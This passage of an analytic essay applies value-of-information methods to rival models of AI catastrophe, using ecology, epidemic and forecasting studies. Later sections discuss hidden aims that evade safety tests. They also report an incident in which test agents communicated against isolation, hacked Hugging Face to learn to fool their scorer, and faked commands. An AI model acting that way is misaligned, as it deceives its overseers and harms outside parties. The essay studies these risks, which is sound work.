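| Biologists remove eggs from nests that only look abandoned | 4.4% | 0.436 | Swap in eggs closer to hatching, 0.662 | 8% |

Food shortage was the second most probable cause, but testing it had almost no value, because restoring the meadows was the best strategy whether or not food was the problem. Human disturbance was less than half as probable, yet testing it was worth nearly a third of the total, because restoring the meadows would be a poor choice if disturbance was the cause.

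The 54% for black flies needs more caution because it depends on one doubtful prediction. The experts predicted that if flies were the cause, it would be better to stop removing eggs than to kill the flies. Runge and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the experts might have been tired or misunderstood a question. Without that prediction, the best strategy under the fly hypothesis would be killing flies, with a score of 0.425. Testing the hypothesis would then lose about three quarters of its value, and human disturbance would become the most valuable cause to test. So this one entry in the table determines which study looks best. An AI decision table could have the same weakness, and its entries would be even harder to check.

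Runge and colleagues also asked which strategy the managers would learn the most from by trying it and watching the results. They would learn little from restoring the meadows, the best strategy for the cranes. With realistic measurement errors, they would learn the most by no longer removing eggs, and almost as much by swapping eggs.

The calculations covered only the eight causes on the list. Runge and colleagues thought the calculations might overstate the value of information if the truth was a mixture of those causes, and might understate it if the truth was something very different. They knew of no way to calculate the value of learning about a cause that nobody had described, and the same difficulty arises with the catch-all model.

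Their method of testing one hypothesis at a time also works for the illustrative AI example. The table shows how many points a definite answer to each question would be worth.

| Question | Without the hedging option | With the hedging option |
|---|---|---|
| Is A right? | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| Is B right? | 6 | 0.4 |
| Is C right? | 7.5 | 4 |
| Which of the three is right? | 13.5 | 5 |

The most valuable single question is whether a sudden takeover is coming, if the government has no hedging option. Adding that option makes the question worth very little, because hedging is nearly as good as strict limits under A. The government should instead ask whether AI will be a normal technology, since it could gain much by dropping the extra precautions only if that is true. For example, a test that was positive with probability 0.9 under C and 0.1 under A and B would be worth 1.8 points even with the hedging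 option.

The values of the single questions don't always add up to the value of perfect information. They do for the cranes and in the right-hand column, because ruling out any one hypothesis leaves the best action unchanged. In the left-hand column they add up to 22, far more than the 13.5 for perfect information. Ruling out A would make the government switch to stronger institutions, which would already secure part of the gain from learning that B or C is right. In Howard's bidding example, the single values added up to less than the value of perfect information.

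### Disagreement about size and disagreement about action

Forecasters of AI risk often argue about how probable a catastrophe is. Epidemiologists had a similar argument about the size of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, ran 37 published Ebola models for a population of 10,000 with ten infectious people at the start. Without any intervention, the models predicted between 184 and 9,887 cases.

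Li and colleagues then used each model to compare five measures: reducing transmission in the community, reducing it in hospitals, reducing it at funerals, taking more patients to hospital, and lowering the death rate among patients. They assumed each measure would change the relevant rates by 30%. Reducing transmission at funerals was best in 22 models, and reducing it in the community was best in 10. Both were usually among the top two measures. Taking more patients to hospital was never best.

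With equal weights on the 37 models, learning which one was right would reduce the expected number of cases by 11%. Li and colleagues calculated that this would have meant 3,266 fewer cases in the 2014 outbreak. They also sorted the models in two ways, by structure (whether a model represented hospitals and funerals separately) and by the number of cases predicted. Learning the right structure would reduce cases by about 9%, compared with only about 1% for learning the right range of case numbers, the question that had attracted most public attention.

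However, the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 37 models, 17 had the simplest structure, which didn't treat hospitals or funerals separately. To represent the measures in these 17, Li and colleagues used averages from the eight most detailed models, so the 17 were bound to rank the measures in much the same way, and all of them put funerals first. Of the other 20 models, ten put the community first and only five put funerals first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these choices may have made the comparison less fair. Counting each published model equally also gave the simplest structure nearly half the total weight, because so many researchers had used it.

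The ranking also depends on how effective each measure would be. If health workers could halve transmission in the community while the other measures stayed 30% effective, the community measure would be best in 32 of the 37 models. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, a follow-up study, therefore adds uncertainty about how well people could carry out the measures. Analyses of AI policies need to include this uncertainty too, because two analysts who agree on the right causal model might still disagree about whether any government could enforce strict limits.

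In other cases, the models disagree about both the size of the problem and the best action. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* tabulates the costs of four control measures for foot-and-mouth disease under three models of how it spreads from farm to farm. One measure is cheapest if the disease spreads as it did in Britain in 2001, and another is cheapest if it spreads less widely. With equal weights on the three models, the best single measure costs £541 million on average. Knowing the right model would lower this average to £479 million, so it would be worth about £61 million. The value falls to about £46 million if the model with the 2001 pattern gets half the weight.

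### Calculating one model at a time

Calculating the value of information under each model and then averaging the results leaves out the value of learning which model is right. In the illustrative AI example, the losses under each model are fixed numbers. If the analyst assumes that A is right, the government chooses strict limits and has nothing left to learn. Likewise, if the analyst assumes B or C, the government chooses the best policy under that model and has nothing left to learn. The value of information is therefore zero under each model, and so is the average, although learning which model is right is worth 13.5 points before the hedging option is added.

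Stevenson (2009), in *Calculating Expected Value of Information (EVPI) in the Presence of Structural Uncertainty*, found a large error of this kind in a study of group therapy for women with postnatal depression in Britain. The study used three possible durations of benefit and three possible costs per woman, giving nine scenarios. In the main scenario, with a benefit lasting 18 months and a cost of £1,000, perfect information was worth £1 per woman. The average across all nine scenarios was £8 when each value was calculated using that scenario's own best decision. When Stevenson kept the decision from the main scenario in all nine, the average was £92. Replacing the separate scenarios with continuous probability distributions also gave £92.

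The first two methods in effect assume that the health service already knows which scenario it is in. A funder who relied on them could reject a study that was well worth its cost, and because postnatal depression is common, the total error would be large.

Keeping one decision in all scenarios works only if that decision has the lowest expected loss overall. Suppose the government in the AI example treated C as its main scenario, because C is the most probable model, and planned ordinary regulation. Its expected loss would be 28, so perfect information would seem to be worth 19 points. But the government could cut its expected loss by 5.5 points without any research by switching to strict limits, so the information is worth only the other 13.5 points.

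Choosing a single model can also make research look almost worthless. *Model Averaging in the Presence of Structural Uncertainty about Treatment Effects*, by Price, Welton and colleagues, compared models of four asthma treatments. Patients in the models move between states of health, and the models differ in which of these movements a treatment affects. The least restrictive model let treatments affect every movement separately. The more restrictive models had standard errors up to eight or nine times smaller than that model's, and their expected losses from uncertainty about the best treatment were several hundred times smaller.

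Some of that reduction may be real if the restrictive models are right. But an analyst who picks one of them and reports that more research is hardly worth paying for has ignored the chance that that model is wrong. Price and colleagues therefore averaged the models and derived a formula for the value of perfect information in the combined model. Averaging changed that value considerably, and the choice of model structure could also change which treatment looked best.

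### Errors inside a model

Averaging works only with models that someone has written down. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott prefer to estimate the errors in a single model. The analyst breaks the model into small calculations and asks whether each one would give the true answer if all its inputs were true. If it might not, she adds an error term, an uncertain correction with its own probability distribution. It is easier to judge how wrong one small calculation might be than to judge the error in the final result.

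Strong and colleagues tried this on a model of a programme to encourage inactive people to exercise. One of the model's calculations added up the health benefits of exercise for heart disease, stroke and diabetes, so it might miss effects on other diseases, as well as injuries from exercise. Another assumed that treating someone with two diseases costs as much as treating each separately. In all, the model needed 48 error terms.

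The error terms left the estimated net benefit at £247 per person but widened the 95% interval from (−£315, £1,002) to (−£886, £1,444). The probability that the programme was worth its cost fell from 77% to 66%. The most important errors were in the calculation of how many people would develop each disease. The original model assumed that the share of people who kept exercising would stay constant. When the model allowed people to give up over time, the estimated benefit fell to £71 and the probability that the programme was worth its cost to 59%.

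The error terms had shown where to improve the model. But because they were centred on zero, they did not indicate that the correction would lower the estimate by more than two thirds. An analyst who adds error terms to a model of AI takeover should therefore not assume that the model's mistakes will cancel out.

An error can also change a model's result a lot without changing the decision. Strong and Oakley (2014), in *When is a model good enough?*, therefore calculate the value of learning the true size of the error terms. They loosely treat this as an upper bound on the value of improving the model, because a better model usually brings new uncertain inputs and so won't remove all the uncertainty. If the bound is small, the existing model is good enough for the decision, even if its predictions are poor.

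In the illustrative AI example, the value of correcting an error depends on which figure is wrong. Suppose that, under A, the loss from stronger institutions is equally likely to be 30 or 70, rather than exactly 50. Before the hedging option is available, learning the true figure would be worth 2.75 points, because the government would choose stronger institutions if the loss was 30. If the uncertainty were instead about the loss from ordinary regulation under A, which might be 40 or 80, the error would be just as large, but learning the true figure would be worth only 0.25 points. With the hedging option available, neither figure would be worth learning, because neither could change the choice.

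Strong and Oakley's bound covers only errors the analyst has thought of and given a plausible size. If she leaves out a way that AI could cause a catastrophe and adds no error term for it, the bound may be small even though the model is badly wrong.

### Putting a price on the information

The value of the test in the AI example is measured in points of loss, but the government has to decide how much money to spend on it. Runge and colleagues had the same problem with their scores for cranes. The government could put a price on the harm, but Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, notes that published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. He proposes comparing costs per unit of risk reduction instead.

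His idea is that research is worth paying for as long as the research and the measure chosen afterwards together reduce at least as much risk per dollar as the best measure without research. Suppose the best measure today costs $10 billion and lowers the risk by two units. Research then points to another measure that also costs $10 billion but lowers the risk by three. At the original rate, three units would be worth $15 billion, so the research is worth up to $5 billion. In symbols,

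value of research = average of (c₁ × r₂ / r₁ − c₂)

where c₁ and r₁ are the cost and risk reduction of the best measure before the research, and c₂ and r₂ are those of the best measure after it.

Barrett illustrated this with two measures against global catastrophes. Tracking and deflecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion and help only against visible asteroids and comets. Storing a year's food for everyone would cost $1.8 trillion, but would also help after a nuclear war or a collision with an undetected dark comet. He used wide ranges for the risks and each measure's effectiveness, and called the model notional.

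Perfect information was worth $400 million if he left out nuclear war and $2 billion if he included it. Without nuclear war, tracking asteroids had a 99.9% chance of being more cost-effective than storing food, so research was very unlikely to change the choice. With nuclear war included, storing food had an 80% chance of being more cost-effective, so research was much more likely to change the choice. An analysis of AI catastrophe that leaves out misuse could undervalue research in the same way, because some measures against misuse might also help against other dangers.

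The dollar figures are less reliable than the comparison. Barrett's derivation assumes that the average of a ratio equals the ratio of the averages, which is generally incorrect. For example, the average of 1/1 and 1/3 is 2/3, but 1 divided by the average of 1 and 3 is 1/2. He also says that research can have a positive value under his formula even if the same measure is best before and after the research. Under the standard definition, such research is worth nothing unless it changes something else, such as how much of the measure to buy.

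A government could keep the standard calculation and use Barrett's idea only to convert the result into money. Suppose that, in the illustrative AI example without the hedging option, the government could lower the expected loss by one point in some other way for $1 billion. The test lowers the expected loss by 4.4 points, so the test would be worth up to $4.4 billion. With the hedging option, the test would be worth nothing, whatever the price per point.

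Barrett wants researchers to assess all the main global catastrophic risks together, and he includes AI accidents and misuse among the possible future risks. He suggests starting with a broad, rough model of the risks and the measures against them, with only upper and lower bounds for the numbers. Researchers would then use value-of-information calculations to decide which part to study in more detail, and repeat the process as the model improved.

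## Finding evidence that tells the models apart

The test in a simulated company was an invented example, so its probabilities were given. A real analyst first has to find such a test. She writes down what each model of AI catastrophe predicts for the next few years and looks for where the predictions differ. She then estimates the likelihood ratio of each possible observation.

George Box and William Hill proposed a statistical method for this search in *Discrimination Among Mechanistic Models* (1967). A chemist might use it when several equations for how a reaction proceeds all fit her measurements so far. For each experiment she could run next, she calculates what each equation predicts. She runs the experiment she expects to reduce her uncertainty about the equations the most, updates the weight she gives each equation, and chooses again. If two equations give almost the same concentration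 after a minute but very different ones after an hour, she should measure after an hour, unless her instrument is too inaccurate by then to show the difference.

Researchers can choose which tests to run in a laboratory, but much of the evidence about AI accidents and AI's effects on jobs and institutions comes from events they can only wait for. They can still decide in advance which events to watch.

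### Where the predictions part

The table adds three possible observations to the earlier example, in which the government gives weights of 0.3 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.5 to C. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Observation by the end of 2029 | Probability under A (sudden takeover) | Probability under B (gradual loss of control) | Probability under C (normal technology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems routinely finish software projects that take a person a month | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
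| A developer finds its AI systems running for weeks on computers nobody assigned to them | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Workers' share of national income falls by five percentage points in a large rich country | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The government shouldn't change its weights in response to the software projects, even though they would make headlines, because all three models predict them equally. Finding AI systems on unassigned computers would raise the weight on A from 30% to 63%, but it wouldn't help decide between B and C, because the likelihood ratio between those two is 1. The fall in workers' income would raise the weight on B from 20% to 48%. If the government wants to know whether AI will gradually displace people, it should therefore track workers' income rather than look for AI systems on unassigned computers.

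To fill in such a table, the analyst needs the probability of the observation if the model is right, which people easily confuse with the probability that the model is right given the observation. She should ask people who believe in the model, and do so before the event, since afterwards they can make almost any model fit. She also has to set a date, a threshold and a judge. Otherwise, people could disagree about whether "AI systems become harder to control" came true in a given year.

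Rival models often make the same near-term predictions, as Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team found at their workshop. Most AI news will therefore be about equally likely under both their models, giving a likelihood ratio close to 1, and finding the exceptions takes deliberate work.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find such exceptions by interview. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The institute defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The interviewees then named events that would change this probability a lot, usually one for each of three dates,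 such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening. The institute offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions.

The answers were usually too vague to forecast. One expert imagined AI effectively blacklisting large numbers of people from some important part of their lives. The institute's staff turned this into a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will freeze the assets of 1% of the population for a year, keep 5% of voters out of a national election, or meet one of several similar thresholds. The interviews produced 75 questions in this way.

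Eight superforecasters then screened the questions, spending about a minute on each. They spent around 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list, estimating the probability of the event and of extinction if it happened. Over two surveys, they rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven concerned experts also rated some, but had time for only three or six each. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 17%.

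### Scoring a question

McCaslin and colleagues score a question by how far the answer is expected to move someone's belief, as a share of the furthest it could move. Write U for the catastrophe and c for the event in question. Then

score = [P(c) D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) D(P(U | not c), P(U))] / H(P(U))

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability is from an old one:

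D(q, p) = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The divisor H is the entropy of the present belief, which is Shannon's measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is the right divisor because H(p) is the average divergence a perfect question would produce. The answer to such a question would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, so the belief would move to 100% with probability p and to zero otherwise.

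Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates average 25%, as they must. The move to 6.2% measures 0.178 bits and the move to 29.7% measures 0.008, so the expected movement is 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.008, or 0.042 bits. Dividing this by 0.811 bits, the entropy of a 25% belief, gives a score of about 5%.

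The score is low because the event probably won't happen and its absence would tell her little, even though its occurrence would cut her estimate by three quarters. A question with an even chance of moving her estimate from 25% to zero or to 50% would score 38%.

### What the forecasters found informative

The table gives average scores for some of the questions.

| Question | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
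|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response hardly lowers the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
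| Experts conclude that small groups will be able to make extinction-level pathogens | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| A leading laboratory's AI system turns out to have deceived people | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence (a platform question) | 2027 | 0.28% | Not asked |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular platform questions (p = .025). Among questions due to resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions.

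McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the platform questions were easy to beat. They chose these questions for popularity, and people who write questions for forecasting sites aren't usually looking for signs of extinction. Two of the ten, one about language models playing chess, scored 0.00%. The result does show that popularity is a poor guide to how informative a question is. But the interview questions for 2030 averaged only 1.2%, so even a carefully chosen near-term question leaves almost all of the uncertainty.

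The highest-scoring question is a good model for wording others. A disaster that killed a million people would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it could also reduce the danger by frightening governments into action. Some forecasters might raise their estimates and others lower them. Specifying in the question that the response fails removes much of this ambiguity.

The question about aligned AGI in 2070 has the opposite fault. A "no" could mean either that AGI doesn't exist or that every AGI is misaligned, and rival models treat these two worlds as near opposites. If the answer was no, the experts would on average raise their estimates by half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters were thinking of a world without any AGI. It would be better to ask separately whether AGI exists and whether any of it is aligned.

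The experts also found the questions for 2050 and 2070 far more informative (an average score of 5.9%) than those for 2030 (0.63%). This fits the failure of the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor to find near-term disagreements. For people worried about takeover, the most informative evidence may not arrive until very capable systems exist.

### How far to trust the scores

With so few forecasters, one answer can decide a ranking. One superforecaster gave the lockouts only a 0.5% chance, but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if they happened. That answer scores 25%, while the other seven forecasters' answers average about 0.5%. Leaving it out would cut the advantage of the interview questions for 2030 from about ninefold to about sixfold. McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers in the average because an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction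 in a larger one. No difference between the average scores of individual questions was statistically significant.

The forecasters' views also drifted. Between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up in early 2024, two of seven superforecasters raised their estimates of the probability of extinction about fourfold, and the group's average rose from 0.25% to 0.94%. Only two survey questions would have moved the superforecasters by more than that.

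Many participants found conditional forecasts hard. Some at first gave answers that made extinction together with the event more probable than extinction alone, which is impossible, and were asked to try again. More fundamentally, the scores measure how people expect to change their minds. The institute can check whether they really would only by asking them again after the questions resolve.

Screening was another weak point. Because the experts were short of time, five people who knew their views well chose the shortlist for them. To test this screening, the institute added a question about AI systems buying goods on their own, which every stand-in had ranked in the bottom half. The experts rated it second among the questions for 2030. The questions that the stand-ins rejected may therefore include better ones for the experts.

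Even a perfectly measured score doesn't show whether the answer would change a decision. In the worked case, the question scores 5% whether a government acts on any risk above 10% or any risk above 5%, but only the government with the 10% threshold would change course after the reassuring event. A high score alone doesn't justify paying for the answer, just as the test in the invented example was worth nothing once the government had a good hedging option.

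The score also measures only changes in the probability of extinction, so it can miss evidence about which model is right. Suppose models A and B each carry a 40% risk of catastrophe and C carries none. Evidence that shifts weight from A to B would leave the total risk unchanged and score zero. But in the invented example, before the hedging option is added, that evidence would lead the government to replace strict limits with stronger institutions. An analyst can fix this by dividing the divergence between the old and new model weights by the entropy of the old ones. The illustrative test in the simulated company then scores about 15%.

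### When the models predict the same observations

An AI system that has passed every safety test may have the aims its developers wanted, or it may have other aims and be hiding them, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Both accounts predict a pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a thousand passes are no more informative than one. If the developers assigned a 10% probability to hidden aims before the tests, they should still assign 10% afterward.

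Repeated testing helps if concealment is imperfect. If a system with hidden aims would slip once in a thousand tests, then 1,000 clean tests would lower the probability that the system has such aims from 10% to about 4%, and 5,000 would lower it to less than 0.1%. This assumes that every test is a fresh chance to slip. If the system would misbehave only in a situation that none of the tests contains, such as having real control over its own training, more tests of the same kind would provide no further evidence.

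The two accounts differ on how the system behaves when it has no reason to think anyone is watching. Developers can therefore make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, or compare how the system behaves when told that people will see the results and when told that they won't. But a more capable system is also better at recognising tests. If it behaves the same way in both conditions, it could have good aims, or it could have suspected a test each time.

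Researchers can also look for differences inside the system. Two systems can give the same answers through different internal calculations, and a system that is hiding something must represent what it is hiding in some form. Researchers can estimate the likelihood ratio of a detection method by training some systems to have a hidden aim and checking how often the method finds it. Suppose the method finds 80% of planted aims and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary systems. If the probability that a system has a hidden aim was 10% before the test, a flag would raise it to 64% and a clean result would lower it to about 2%. But planted aims may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. If the method found only 20% of accidental aims, a clean result would lower the probability only to about 9%.

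A system's training history is also evidence. If training repeatedly rewarded cheating that went unnoticed, hidden aims become more probable, even if the finished system looks good. Developers can also study earlier and weaker versions, which might have had bad aims before they had the skill to conceal them. Goertzel's "sordid stumble" hypothesis predicts that such systems would reveal those aims. But if clumsy deception appears in early versions and then disappears, developers still have to work out whether training removed the deception or only made it harder to detect.

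### The Hugging Face incident

The evidence from 2025, such as the olympiad result, did more to distinguish between views about the pace of AI than between views about control. The events of July 2026 have more to do with control.

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

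OpenAI first said its AI was after secret information it could use to cheat, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The investigators came to a different view of the motive, which Cotra (2026) explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The agents already had a way to get the answer to any task in the test, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool the scorer.

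This matters for choosing between the models because a way to deceive whoever checks the work would be useful for almost any aim, whereas a stolen answer is useful for one task. That general usefulness is central to Carlsmith's argument about power. But the agents were using the deception to pass a test, and nothing in Cotra's account shows them seeking lasting control.

Cotra nevertheless finds the incident alarming. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of this kind was a single agent that edited a test or looked up its answers. She thinks the July attack is more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. It could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, complains in The Indian Express'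 *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that a corner shop has to satisfy more safety rules to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI does to run thousands of agents.

Sceptical writers put more of the blame on the people and systems around the agents. WNYC reports that some experts think OpenAI is wrongly blaming the technology. The title of Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* calls the incident "a systems problem more than an alignment problem", and Haldar would prefer an account written as drily as an air-crash report, rather than one that describes agents as excited or sacrificing themselves. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts about 17,600 recovered actions by the agents but denies that they show a rogue AI. He wants to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed.

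Both readings fit the main facts. Poor isolation made the attack possible, and the agents used the opportunity in ways nobody had asked for. Narayanan and Kapoor's model and Carlsmith's both allow for incidents like this one. The incident doesn't settle the old dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel either. The agents gave themselves away, as Goertzel would expect, but The Indian Express reports that for two months nobody realised what they were doing.

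Some details distinguish the models better. One reader of Cotra's post suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. If so, an agent shouldn't give up its own task. Yet Cotra reports that agents often risked failure to get information for the group, and helped others when it did nothing for their own results. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but it doesn't establish that the agents shared a plan for power, since agents trained on human writing might also imitate human teamwork.

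Further tests could separate the readings better. If the trouble was mostly poor isolation, secure containers would solve it. If the agents' aims were at fault, the containers would stop the break-ins but not the attempts, so researchers should count attempts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. If changing the training ended the behaviour even in unfamiliar settings, that would favour the normal-technology model, whereas behaviour that kept returning in new forms would favour takeover.

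Gaps in the evidence affect every interpretation of it. OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to a week. The investigators had too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk said the agents' own reasoning often swayed the AI analysis. The investigators didn't notice the model lying to them, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they weren't confident they would have. The analysis would have looked much the same whether the model was honest or lying skilfully. The investigators' dependence on AI is also weak evidence for the gradual model, in which people become unable to do essential work without it.

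A year without reports of another such incident will also be hard to interpret. It could mean that OpenAI fixed the problem, or that later agents hid their activity better. Cotra points out that these agents concentrated on fooling a scorer and made little effort to hide from people. And because reporting is voluntary, companies may not disclose every incident.

### The cruxes that may already have resolved

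McCaslin and colleagues expected their questions to start resolving in 2030, but some can resolve earlier. Their question about deception is whether, by 2030, an AI system from one of the top three laboratories does something its designers didn't intend, and a resulting inquiry finds that it may have deceived its developers or deployers. On a plain reading, this has already happened, since Cotra says that agents in about 7% of the transcripts pretended to run one command while running another. A strict judge might object that the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not a person. No forecasting site is due to settle this, because McCaslin and colleagues posted four of their other questions for public forecasting but not this one.

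The power-seeking question, one of the four, resolves yes only if developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $5 million after it has done something on a list that includes hacking. The hacking has happened. But GPT-5.6 Sol was still in use when the investigators arrived, so the other condition is unmet unless OpenAI shut down another system because of the attack, such as the unnamed research prototype that also took part.

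If the deception question counts as resolved, the earlier forecasts give a likelihood ratio that was fixed in advance. The concerned experts had given it a 66% chance and the superforecasters 32%, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should now give the experts about two thirds of the weight. This shift is modest and is based on the averages of five experts and eight superforecasters.

It would also do little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together. The experts said such an event would raise their estimates of extinction by only about a tenth, because most of them already expected it. The superforecasters said it would roughly triple theirs, but that would raise an estimate of 0.25% only to about 0.75%.

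## Valuing evidence for people who start from different beliefs

In the invented example, the government is weighing models A (sudden takeover), B (gradual loss of control) and C (normal technology). Suppose it has two advisers, one concerned and one sceptical, who accept its loss figures but not the weights it gives the models. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what evidence would be worth to the government and to each adviser if each made the decision alone, without the hedging option.

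| | Concerned adviser | Undecided government | Sceptical adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on A, B and C | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.02, 0.08, 0.90 |
| Best policy now | Strict limits | Strict limits | Ordinary regulation |
| Expected loss of that policy | 24.5 | 22.5 | 5.2 |
| Value of perfect information | 7.5 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| Value of the test in a simulated company | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
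| Value of learning whether workers' income falls | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A positive test would raise the sceptic's weight on A only from 2% to 7%, and he would keep ordinary regulation. A negative test would lower the concerned adviser's weight on A from 70% to 39%. She would then switch to stronger institutions, but they would be only about one point better than strict limits, so the test is worth little to her.

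The two people who disagree most about takeover therefore have little reason to pay for a test of it. The government would pay far more because it is close to changing its mind. The sceptic would get more from the figures on workers' income, since he thinks gradual loss of control is four times as likely as takeover, and ordinary regulation would be a serious mistake if control were being lost gradually.

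### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

Real forecasters also differ in which questions they think have answers that would change their forecasts. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which produced the estimates of 20% and 0.12% that the pooling rules combined so differently.

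The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned people, either AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes.

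The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had reacted to the recent release of GPT-4.

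Each group could summarise the other's best arguments accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. The groups seem to have started from different views of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived.

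Rosenberg and colleagues drew 37 forecasting questions from about 250 ideas for cruxes, all but one due to resolve by about 2030. They scored each question by how far the answer should move a participant's own belief, the same measure McCaslin and colleagues used for their interview questions. The most informative 2030 question for the concerned group, at 2.4%, was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The answer to that question should not move the median sceptic's belief at all. The sceptics' most informative question, at 1.15%, was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

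So each group most wanted to know whether people like themselves would change their minds. Beyond that, the concerned group cared about a solution to alignment or a war between great powers, while the sceptics cared about new lethal technologies or an AI system that swung an election. The answers to six questions would not have changed the view of the median member of either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before companies deploy AI.

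### The value of discrimination

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between them. To measure the disagreement between two forecasts, p and q, they add the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions. The sum simplifies to

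disagreement(p, q) = (p − q) log₁₀ (odds of p / odds of q)

and then

value of discrimination = disagreement now − [π × disagreement if the event happens + (1 − π) × disagreement if it doesn't]

Here π is the probability of the event. The two people may disagree about it too, so π is the probability implied by the geometric mean of their odds.

In an example from the study, Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%. Alice is 99% sure that AGI is coming, and Bob is 99% sure that it isn't. If AGI arrived, both would put the risk at 60%. If it didn't, Alice would stay at 60% and Bob would drop to 0.4%. Their disagreement is 1.28 now, and would be zero with AGI and 1.53 without it. The compromise probability of AGI is 50%, so their expected disagreement after learning whether it arrives is 0.77. The value of discrimination is the expected reduction, 1.28 − 0.77, or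 about 0.52, which is two fifths of their current disagreement.

No 2030 question in the real study came close to that. The best one asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It was the most useful shared question for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The pair in the middle of the ranking had the aliases Blake and Yael.

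| | Probability of a yes | Risk now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

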